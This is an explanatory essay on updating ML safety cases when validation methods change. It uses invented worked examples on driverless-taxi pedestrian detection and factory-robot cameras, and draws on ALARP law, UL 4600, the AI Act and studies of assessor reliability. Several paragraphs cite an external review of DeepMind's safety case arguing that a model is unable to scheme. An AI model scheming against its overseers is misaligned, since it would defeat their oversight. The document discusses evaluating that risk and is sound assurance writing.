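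The decision also depends on the size of the repair to the safety argument. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, list new standards, laws and best practices among the events that should prompt work on a safety argument after release, though they expect most of the useful knowledge to come from the field. Repairs range from adjusting a threshold to restructuring the argument, and sometimes the developer finds a flaw in the template it built the argument from. The paper's example of such a flaw involves a driverless truck that has to stop safely if it meets conditions outside its operating domain, such as heavy snow. The template included claims that the truck measures the snowfall correctly and recognises that it has left its operating domain, but no claim that it then carries out the stopping manoeuvre.

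A full round of new tests may take months, so the developer should first try the method on a small sample, preferably from conditions where the old evidence is limited and a failure would do the most harm. It should run the old method on the same cases and write down beforehand which results would change its plans. It can also try the new method on deliberately damaged copies of the detector, as Kim and colleagues did with coverage measures, to see whether the method finds the known faults. Finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence. If the new test would expose a failure in 1% of cases, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none.

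### A worked example: rain at night

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis, and its safety case sets a target for the pedestrian detector of at most 2 missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters. The company has run 30,000 tests without a miss. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A perfect record does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

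(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 30,000 tests, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 per 10,000. This is half the target, so the company's claim looks comfortable.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of the encounters the taxis will have. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, stress that reliability depends on how people use a system, which engineers describe in an operational profile. Testing against such a profile is established practice for conventional software, but they found only two earlier studies that did so explicitly for ML. Their own method combines the profile with evidence on how often small changes to an input cause errors, and they tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground robot.

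Now a new edition of the standard requires a separate bound for each condition, weighted by the share of encounters that occur in it. The company's staff first label the weather and time of day in a random sample of 2,000 test recordings and find about 20 from rainy nights. Traffic records suggest that there should be about 100. The staff then label the remaining recordings.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Tests, none with a miss | Bound within the condition | Contribution to the total |
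|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 5% | 300 | 100 per 10,000 | 0.05 × 3/300 = 5 per 10,000 |
| All other conditions | 95% | 29,700 | About 1 per 10,000 | 0.95 × 3/29,700 = about 1 per 10,000 |
| Total | 100% | 30,000 | | About 6 per 10,000 |

The total is three times the target, although the detector is unchanged and has passed every test. The old calculation did not show the problem because rainy nights made up 1% of the tests but 5% of the encounters.

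To see how much this matters, the company can multiply the gap between the bound U and the target T by the number of encounters per month, E, and by the number of months t before it has an answer:

misses beyond the target that the evidence cannot exclude = (U − T) × E × t

At 100,000 encounters a month, this is up to 0.0004 × 100,000 = 40 misses a month. Waiting six months for the next release would mean up to 240 misses.

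These figures are bounds, not estimates. The detector found every pedestrian in the 300 rainy-night tests, so its true miss rate there could be very close to zero. The figure of 40 reflects the company's limited evidence, and reporting it as 40 extra misses a month would be misleading.

Each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%. The total of 6 per 10,000 therefore holds with at least 90% confidence. To reach at least 95%, the company could use a 97.5% bound for each condition, which replaces the 3 in the formula with about 3.7 and raises the total.

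Excluding rainy nights from the operating domain immediately solves the problem on paper, because the bound for the remaining encounters is about 1 per 10,000. The company then needs evidence that the taxis reliably notice rain at night and stop taking passengers, a claim like the one about snow in the truck example.

The other solution is more testing. If the other conditions account for about 1 of the 2 permitted misses per 10,000, rainy nights can account for the other. Showing that they stay within that limit requires about 1,450 rainy-night tests without a miss, or 1,150 more if the original 300 still count. With the stricter 97.5% bounds, the company would need about 2,250 in total. The tests have to be reasonably independent, because a thousand frames from one wet evening on one street provide far less evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

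A good detector could still fail this plan. Suppose it really misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on rainy nights, which adds only 0.5 per 10,000 to the total. It would then have only about a 32% chance of getting through 1,150 more tests without a miss. If the company allows for one miss, it needs about 2,300 rainy-night tests in total. It has to choose between these plans before it starts, because if it keeps testing until the figure looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level is no longer valid.

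### How finely to divide the conditions

Adding bounds is simple, but it assumes the worst about every condition at once. Suppose the company divided its encounters into 20 equally common conditions and ran 1,500 tests in each without a miss. The tests would match real use perfectly and still total 30,000, but the bounds would add up to 20 per 10,000.

When no test has failed, a joint calculation avoids most of this. It looks for the worst combination of miss rates under which 30,000 clean tests would still have a 5% chance of happening. In that combination, all the misses fall in the condition with the fewest tests for its share of encounters, so the bound is

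3 × the largest value of (share of encounters ÷ number of tests)

This gives 1 per 10,000 for the 20 balanced conditions and 5 per 10,000 for the taxis, both with the full 95% confidence. The taxis still fail, but 750 rainy-night tests would be enough instead of 1,450. The company should agree on the calculation with its assessor before seeing new results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever calculation passes.

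Real detectors do differ between conditions. Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on 10,000 driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found. The overall figure was 65%. In clear daylight it was also 65%, on rainy nights it was 58% of 375 people, and in fog at dawn or dusk it was 5 people out of 22. (These are results for single images, so they say little about how often a car would miss a pedestrian throughout an encounter.)

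They recommend improving the model where performance is poor and data are plentiful, and collecting more data where performance looks adequate but uncertain. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group and suggest restricting use there or testing there first. Restricting use seems right, but 5 out of 22 does not look adequate. Unless those 22 people came from only a few images, this result is already good evidence that the detector does worse in fog.

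The labels for the conditions can also be wrong. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into other conditions to imitate a faulty weather classifier. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, while the estimate for foggy dawns rose visibly after only a few false additions. Mislabelling therefore does the most damage in rare conditions, where a developer has the least data for checking the labels.

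### How much effort is reasonable?

British health and safety law requires many risks to be as low as is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and could leave the risk alone only if these were in "gross disproportion" to it.

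Unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly proportionate. There is no formula for the cases in between. In its more detailed principles, HSE says that the disproportion may be larger when the risk is larger, and that inspectors should ignore whether a particular company can afford the measure.

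In most cases nobody has to do this calculation, because HSE accepts established good practice as enough. But good practice changes, for reasons that HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says include new technology, falling costs, better knowledge of a hazard and changes in the level of risk people will accept. When a code moves to a higher standard, the operator of an existing plant should examine whether the plant can meet it, and upgrade if this is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that an old plant may not be able to match a new one, and looks for partial upgrades or alternatives. It will also accept looser controls if good evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people thought.

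These rules are about physical precautions such as guards and ventilation, whereas a validation test makes people safer only if the developer acts on the result. A fair comparison therefore weighs the cost of the new tests against the harm that the old evidence cannot rule out and that a repair or restriction would prevent if the fault turned out to be real.

Suppose each rainy-night test costs £400, so 1,150 tests cost £460,000, and a taxi hits one in every hundred pedestrians that its detector misses. Forty misses a month beyond the target would then mean about five people hit each year. Even though this is an upper bound, it makes £460,000 hard to call grossly disproportionate. A much smaller company with 500 encounters a month would pay the same for the tests, but its excess would be at most 0.2 misses a month, or one person hit in about 40 years. It could not use its limited funds as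 an argument against testing, but it could point out how few people are at risk.

However, the small company could not keep its claim, because 300 tests are not enough evidence for the target, even if it has a good reason for not running 1,150. If more testing would be grossly disproportionate, the company has to narrow the claim, in this case by keeping its taxis off the road on rainy nights.

Under HSE's principles, if a measure is too expensive for a whole system, the operator should check whether it is reasonable where the risk is highest or the cost lowest. An ML developer can make the same check for individual operating conditions, and need not repeat 29,700 good tests to fix a gap in 300.

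### Choosing a response

| What the developer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A dangerous failure that it can reproduce, or a target that the remaining evidence no longer supports | Restrict use at once, and update |
| The same, but no restriction would make people safer | Update now, and set a date for stopping if the new evidence has not arrived |
| A target that the evidence still supports, with a smaller margin | Update at the next release |
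| No effect on any claim that matters for safety | Record the reason, and what would reopen the question |

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to restrict use, from larger safety margins, such as driving more slowly, to closing off certain areas, to grounding the whole fleet. The time available to respond depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has grown, the same two quantities that determined the figure of 40 misses a month.

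Restricting a system does not always make people safer. HSE expects companies to subtract from a measure's benefit any risk from the same hazard that the measure shifts to other people. If the taxis stay in the depot on rainy nights, their passengers may travel in cars whose drivers also fail to see pedestrians. The problem is clearer if the detector is part of an emergency-braking system that backs up a human driver, because switching it off on rainy nights would probably make pedestrians less safe, even if it missed one person in every hundred. The manufacturer would do better to leave it on, withdraw the claim about rainy nights and tell drivers not to rely on it then.

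Experts disagree about whether a product may stay in use while its safety case has a known gap. Loba and colleagues say the safety argument for an automated vehicle should never be invalid after release. Aviation is more permissive. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* summarises European guidance on defects in aircraft already in service, which has the manufacturer assess the remaining increase in risk and limit it to a small fraction of the aircraft's life. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes an appendix on "time at risk" situations in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

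A time-limited claim may satisfy both views. For eight weeks, the taxi company could replace its original claim with one that states a bound of 6 per 10,000 for rainy nights, the 80 additional misses this could mean, and the claim's expiry date. The company would have to persuade its assessor that this risk was acceptable, or stop running on rainy nights.

### What field evidence can add

UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators to check their safety cases against experience. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured value that has a threshold and is attached to a claim in the safety case. A camera's rate of missed objects is not an indicator on its own, because whether 1% is good enough depends on what the rest of the car does. If an indicator crosses its threshold,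 the claim is false, and the developer has to find out what the argument overlooked.

The taxi company could use a limit of 20 missed pedestrians per 100,000 encounters, with a separate limit for rainy nights. At 100,000 encounters a month, one month of field data would include about 5,000 on rainy nights, almost 17 times as many as in the original tests. If the detector missed nobody in those 5,000, rainy nights would add only about 0.3 per 10,000 to the total bound, and the taxis would easily meet their target.

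A detector does not record the people it misses, so the company needs a second source, such as a laser scanner or staff who review recordings. If that source catches only a fraction d of the misses, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). A source that catches half of them still leaves the company within its target. But rain at night may affect the second source as well, and the company has to estimate d in the conditions it knows least about.

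The company could run the detector in shadow mode, in which the software processes the camera images but a human drives the car, to avoid exposing pedestrians to the risk it wants to measure. This takes longer and costs more, and a human may drive differently from the taxi.

Ratiu and colleagues explain that a claim can be false even when its indicator stays within its threshold, and that developers can attach indicators to only some of the claims in a large safety case. Under UL 4600, a developer cannot rely only on lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen. The developer also needs leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which may give earlier warning. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. For example, if a crash occurs and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, the set of indicators has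 a gap.

A single bad event may not falsify a claim either. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain kind per 100 million km. Suppose a fleet has one such incident in its first 10 million km. If its true rate is exactly on budget, the chance of at least one incident by then is about 10%, so the incident is a reason to look closely but not a strong reason to reject the claim. The chance of two or more is about one in 200, so a second incident should change the developer's mind about the claim.

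Field records also come from a particular version of the model. For AI systems that change often, Lee and colleagues recommend that developers link indicators to claims and keep timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. After retraining, 5,000 good encounters with the old detector support the new one only as far as the developer can show that the two behave alike on rainy nights.

### Would this lead to constant rework?

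Researchers publish new ML tests every week, and a developer who reacted to all of them would have little time for other work. The developer should be able to rule out most of them after a short reading because they do not affect any claim in the safety case. The developer can then use the sample and the arithmetic to rule out others with fairly little effort, before anybody commits to a full round of testing.

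For the changes that remain, Abeywickrama and colleagues would use their cost tags and each claim's importance for safety to rank the work and to decide whether each item of evidence needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. Tools can repeat the low-effort checks for low-impact claims, and people can concentrate on the claims most important for safety.

Developers can also combine adopting a new method with other planned work. HSE expects companies to use planned maintenance to install improvements that would not justify a shutdown on their own. Nuclear operators update their safety cases after specific events separately from the periodic review, but ONR says such events may influence the timing of a review so that the two coincide. An ML developer can adopt the method at the next release, when it has to repeat most of its tests anyway. This works well for a model that the developer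 retrains every month, but if the next release is three years away, the developer should set a date instead of waiting for it.

Postponed problems add up. Suppose the taxi company's bound had been 1 per 10,000, and it put off four small problems that each added 0.3. Each decision would be reasonable by itself, but together they would raise the bound to 2.2, which is above the target. The company should therefore keep a running total of what the postponed problems add to the bound, and check the resulting bound against the target each time it postpones another.

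### What if the new method is itself unsound?

Adopting a new method early is risky because researchers may soon come to doubt it, as they did with neuron coverage within two years. HSE is cautious for similar reasons and tells its staff not to treat a practice as the required standard just because a few employers have adopted it.

This objection is a good reason not to replace old evidence with new, but a much weaker reason not to try the new method on a sample. A failure that a new method finds is often easy to check without trusting the method. Anybody could run Pei and colleagues' darkened photograph through the steering network and see it turn towards the guardrail, whether or not neuron coverage was a good measure of testing. If a tool reports a counterexample to a network's robustness, a developer can check it by running the image through the network, whereas a reported proof may be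 the result of a bug in the tool.

A developer can act on reproducible failures found with an immature method while giving little weight to a pass. It should keep the old evidence and run both methods side by side until other groups have confirmed that the new one works. This duplicates some testing, and HSE's gross disproportion test can help the developer decide how long to continue.

The developer should check that a failure matters in real use before restricting a product. A picture that no camera would ever take may expose a weakness in the network without endangering any pedestrian. But a developer who dismisses a failure has to explain why it doesn't matter in real use, and can't dismiss it just because the method that found it is new.

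### What if the developer waits for certainty?

Waiting to adopt a new method can look responsible, particularly if the existing method is still on an official list. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered how long a company may rely on such official guidance. The case concerned hearing loss among knitting workers in the English Midlands. A 1972 government code recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels over a working day. Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years at about 85 decibels and had lost some of her hearing.

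The judges decided by three votes to two that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a European proposal for a lower limit became generally known. They allowed two more years for protective measures, so liability began in 1990. The Court of Appeal had allowed only six to nine months. Two companies already understood the danger by the beginning of 1983, so their potential liability began in 1985. The two dissenting judges thought that enough information had been available by 1976 and that ear protection would not have cost much.

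The principles that the UK Supreme Court quoted from earlier judgments fit validation methods well, although the case concerned employers and noise, and a court might treat a driverless taxi quite differently. An employer may follow a general practice unless newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and "not be too slow to apply it". An employer who knows more than average may have to do more than average. But a court should be slow to blame somebody for "not ploughing a lone furrow".

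A developer that has divided its tests by weather and seen the gap on rainy nights resembles the two better-informed companies, and it can no longer defend itself by pointing to a list that everyone else follows. Developers who avoid looking also have a duty to keep up to date, and the dissenting judges would have held the average employer liable for failing to use a calculation that anyone could have done with a published British Standard.

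Waiting may never bring certainty. Researchers were still arguing about coverage measures nine years after they proposed the first one. A developer that decides to wait should write down which result would settle the question, who will produce it, and when the developer will act if nobody has. For each month the taxi company waits, its evidence cannot rule out up to 40 missed pedestrians. About 1,150 tests on wet nights would answer most of the question.

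## What should an assessor ask for?

A developer who keeps an old method will usually have to defend that choice to an assessor. Some assessors can order new tests, while others can do little more than point out a gap in the argument.

### What an assessor can demand

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, this assessor mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, while experts in the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements and leaves out the contents of the safety case.

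This division matters when a method loses credibility. If a claim about sufficient testing relies on a neuron-coverage report, an audit of completeness and traceability might find nothing wrong, because the claim is linked to evidence. The developer's own experts have to recognise that neuron coverage is weak evidence of sufficient testing. The assessor can still ask where the self-assessment considered the research on neuron coverage, and treat any omission as a gap.

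A notified body has stronger powers under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Act, lists them:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and necessary for its work.
- It may require the developer to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
- If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
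- It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons.

The last condition affects robustness testing, because the strongest attacks on image classifiers often use the network's own parameters. Before running such an attack itself, a notified body would normally have to ask the developer to run it.

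The notified body must also audit the developer periodically, and it may run additional tests on certified systems during these audits. It could therefore try a new validation method on an unchanged system. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so nobody knows how notified bodies will use these powers.

ISO/IEC 17065 sets general rules for organisations that certify products. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a European technical report, identifies it as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), from the IEC's certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause.

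When a certification scheme introduces new or revised requirements, Clause 7.10 requires the certifier to ensure that "these changes are communicated to all clients" they affect, then verify that those clients have implemented them and take whatever action the scheme requires. The clause sets no deadline, so the scheme has to set one. The certifier must also consider other changes, such as new information about whether a certified product meets its requirements. If it decides it need not re-evaluate the product, it must record why.

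Other clauses limit what a certifier can ask for. It evaluates products against specified standards and similar documents, and must stay within the scope of the certification. A new research paper therefore cannot create a requirement, but it can give the certifier a reason to doubt that a product still meets an existing one. The certifier may explain its findings to a developer, such as that the fog test no longer supports a claim, but it may not offer its clients consultancy, so it should not design the replacement test.

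This wording dates from 2012. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025), a draft amendment would mostly have updated terminology and clarified the role of certification schemes, but ISO lists that project as cancelled.

### Questions for a developer who has kept the old method

Whatever its formal powers, an assessor can put five questions to the developer:

1. How and when did you notice the change?
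2. Which claims rely on the older method?
3. What happened when you tried the new one?
4. What limits apply in the meantime?
5. When will you review the decision, and what would make you review it sooner?

To test the developer's monitoring, the assessor should first ask how the developer learned of the change. If it learned from the assessor's letter, it has probably missed other changes, and the assessor should ask for a record of what its staff read and when.

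A developer with a well-tagged safety case can answer the second question in an afternoon, but the assessor should form its own view before reading the answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers judge which parts of a case are weakest, and how much risk remains, before they see the developer's assessment, because otherwise they tend to adopt it.

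The assessor needs to know how many cases the developer ran in the trial, how it chose them and whether it wrote down beforehand which results would change its plans. It can be acceptable for the developer not to have run a trial if no important claim depends on the old method.

A limit is useful only if someone can check that people observe it. The DeepMind safety case covered the Gemini 2.5 Pro model and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers considered this boundary too informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. A review date should come with a list of events that would trigger an earlier review.

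### A poor answer and a good one

Suppose a company makes a camera system that stops a factory robot when somebody comes too close. Its safety case claims that the system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 when the lens is dirty. The evidence is 4,000 images with smears drawn by software, in which the system missed nobody. Researchers then show that real oil on a lens spoils images in ways that drawn smears do not. (The case and all its figures are invented.) The assessor sends the five questions, and the company replies:

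> We are aware of recent research on lens contamination. Our system passed every test in the current edition of the standard, and customers have used it at 200 sites for three years without an accident. The new method is not mandatory and is still immature. We will continue to monitor developments.

The reply does not identify the claim in doubt and contains no trial result, limit or date, though every sentence in it may be true. The assessor did not ask whether the method was mandatory. The accident record means little unless somebody knows how often people approached the robot while the lens was dirty.

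A better reply would be:

> One of our engineers found the paper on 3 March during our monthly literature check. It affects one claim, that the system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 through a dirty lens. Our claims about clean lenses do not rely on the drawn smears. In April we photographed people through used lenses from customers' sites. The system missed nobody in 300 images taken through lightly marked lenses, but 300 images are too few to support our claim, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Through heavily oiled lenses it missed 6 people in 100 images, so the claim is false for heavy oil and we have withdrawn it there. Since 2 May, operators have had to clean the lens at the start of each shift before the robot runs at full speed. By 30 September we will have tested 3,000 images through lightly marked lenses. We will review the decision on that date, or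 immediately if any site reports a missed person.

The second reply contains worse news than the first, but the assessor can check it and find its weak points. Oil may build up again within an hour of cleaning, in which case the robot should stay at reduced speed all day until September. The 300 images may also have come from only five lenses.

The defeater cards designed by Gohar and colleagues would suit such an answer. Besides the claim, the response and the remaining risk, a card has space for underlying assumptions and for limitations such as disagreements and project constraints. The company could record there that only four customers had sent it lenses.

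### How reliably do reviewers find flaws?

An assessor may miss the flaws in a good answer. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, is one of the few studies that compared reviewers directly. Two of the researchers each read the same three real safety cases, drawn from a survey of public ones, and independently marked any reasoning they thought faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which of the marked passages were really flawed.

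| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Managing all European air traffic as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, after the reviewers agreed that one was not a flaw |

Part of the difference in the first case arose because the argument repeated one faulty inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances while B marked them all. But the four shared findings were all of that type. The reviewers found 13 flaws of other types, none of which both had found.

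The overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws both reviewers missed. If they worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the total would be about

(found by A × found by B) / found by both

For the second case this is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, which suggests that about six flaws escaped both reviewers. Some flaws are easier to spot than others, so the true number is probably higher. But the study had only two reviewers, both among its authors, and two of the three safety cases were preliminary. The reviewers judged the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

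Evidence from a neighbouring field also suggests that how much reviewers agree depends on what they are asked. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether an automatic checker's findings about software specifications were valid. They were unanimous on six of the 18 findings that all five judged. Two reviewers picked at random agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13. This was partly because reviewers disagreed about which behaviour a new specification should preserve, which is a matter of aims as much as facts. When three reviewers judged something narrower, whether each of 19 test questions was relevant, kappa was 0.77.

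Assessors rely heavily on this kind of reading. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with experience of real safety and security cases, whom they recruited through their own networks. All 19 used review, but only five described checking each step of the reasoning. Twelve had used defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. One participant's company had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When the team first searched deliberately for defeaters, it found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

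The length of safety cases makes careful review harder. *LLMs as Judges* cites an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may end up checking how it is presented rather than whether it is sound. Language models could help, but the four models in that 2025 study sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. Current models are much more capable, so they would probably help an assessor more than those results suggest.

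A thorough review takes considerable effort. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the DeepMind safety case, or roughly four person-months. They first read it separately, and those with more experience of AI, its evaluation and safety assurance immediately noticed more problems. Two members then each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. The team also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the natural tendency of a safety case's writers to look for support. At the end, the reviewers went back to their first impressions and found several good points that nobody had followed up, including that the case covered whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

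### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

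In 2009, *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). It concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

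The poor answer about the dirty lens relies on the same assumption. Nimrods had flown for decades with a serious fire risk that had not yet caused a disaster, and the camera company could have a similar hidden fault despite three years without an accident.

The inquiry also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, shared responsibility for the failure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave listed "audits of process only" among the shortcomings of the military system, along with excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. Assessors under UL 4600 face the same risk, since an audit of completeness and traceability can easily become an audit of paperwork.

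The Haddon-Cave inquiry proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected this one. The new name might have encouraged authors to look for dangers instead of arguing for a conclusion they already believed, but an assessor can also encourage this by first asking how the developer tried to prove itself wrong.

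### Disagreement, missing skills and rivals

If two assessors disagree about whether the camera company may keep its old test, the results of Greenwell and colleagues suggest that neither should dismiss a flaw because the other missed it. In the second safety case, 10 of the 14 flaws that both reviewers later accepted had each been noticed by only one of them.

Each assessor should write down which claim is in dispute and what evidence would change their mind. A trial can settle a disagreement about how oil affects an image, but the regulator or the owner of the certification scheme has to decide how many missed people are acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 17065, explanations of how to apply a standard must come from impartial and competent people, and the certifier must provide those explanations on request. People who took no part in the original decision must handle appeals. If the disputed claim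 matters for safety, the stricter limit on use should apply until the dispute is settled.

Developers could also exploit disagreement by looking for a lenient assessor. Under Annex VII, a developer must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body.

An assessor may also lack skill in the new method. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier that receives an application for an unfamiliar type of product or standard must make sure it is competent, record its reasons for accepting the work, and decline if it lacks any necessary skill. It can hire a laboratory for the testing, but it remains responsible for the result and must tell the client in advance so that the client can object. The DeepMind review shows that a mixed team can work well, since some members had never worked on a safety case but contributed other knowledge. An assessor who lacks the skill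 to judge a new method can still rerun a failure that the method found.

The third difficulty arises when the assessor has already required a competitor to use the new method. ISO/IEC 17065 requires non-discriminatory procedures, so an assessor who demanded photographs through real lenses from one company needs a reason not to demand them from another. The assessor can treat both companies equally without demanding identical tests, because reliable field records from dirty lenses may support the claim just as well. The assessor should apply the same requirement to both and record why it accepted different evidence.

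The assessor may know that the old test is unsound only because the rival's unpublished results showed it. The assessor must keep those results confidential unless the rival agrees to release them, but can still ask the second company how it knows that drawn smears resemble oil. That question is about the link between the company's own evidence and its claim, so it doesn't need to mention anyone else's product.

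### Asking for too much or too little

Asking for too much evidence wastes money, as manufacturers complained in the dispute over retesting medical devices, and it can also make products less safe. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution produces long safety cases full of evidence included "just in case", and can lead assessors to reject good systems. Every unnecessary test report makes the important ones harder to find. New tests can delay a useful repair, as in the earlier example of the detector that missed people in wheelchairs.

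An assessor that asks for too little puts people at risk who never agreed to it, such as the workers near the robot. Fear of blame after an accident may offset the assessor's wish to keep a paying client, but nobody is likely to blame it for delaying an improvement.

An assessor should ask questions freely but order few tests, because tests take far more work. In the invented case, the assessor has good reason to request 2,700 more images taken through lightly marked lenses, because the safety claim depends on them, but doesn't need the clean-lens tests repeated.

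The assessor also has options other than full approval or refusal. When a certifier establishes that a product does not meet a requirement, ISO/IEC 17065 allows it to continue certification under conditions such as closer surveillance, narrow the scope, or suspend or withdraw the certificate. For the camera system, the certifier could exclude heavily oiled lenses from the scope and require reduced speed until September. Suspension would be appropriate if the system also missed people through clean lenses.

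A quick rejection can also be useful. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case said that if they had been in close contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early because of the gaps they found at the beginning, and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. An assessor who received the camera company's first reply could send it back the same day and ask only which claim depends on the drawn smears.
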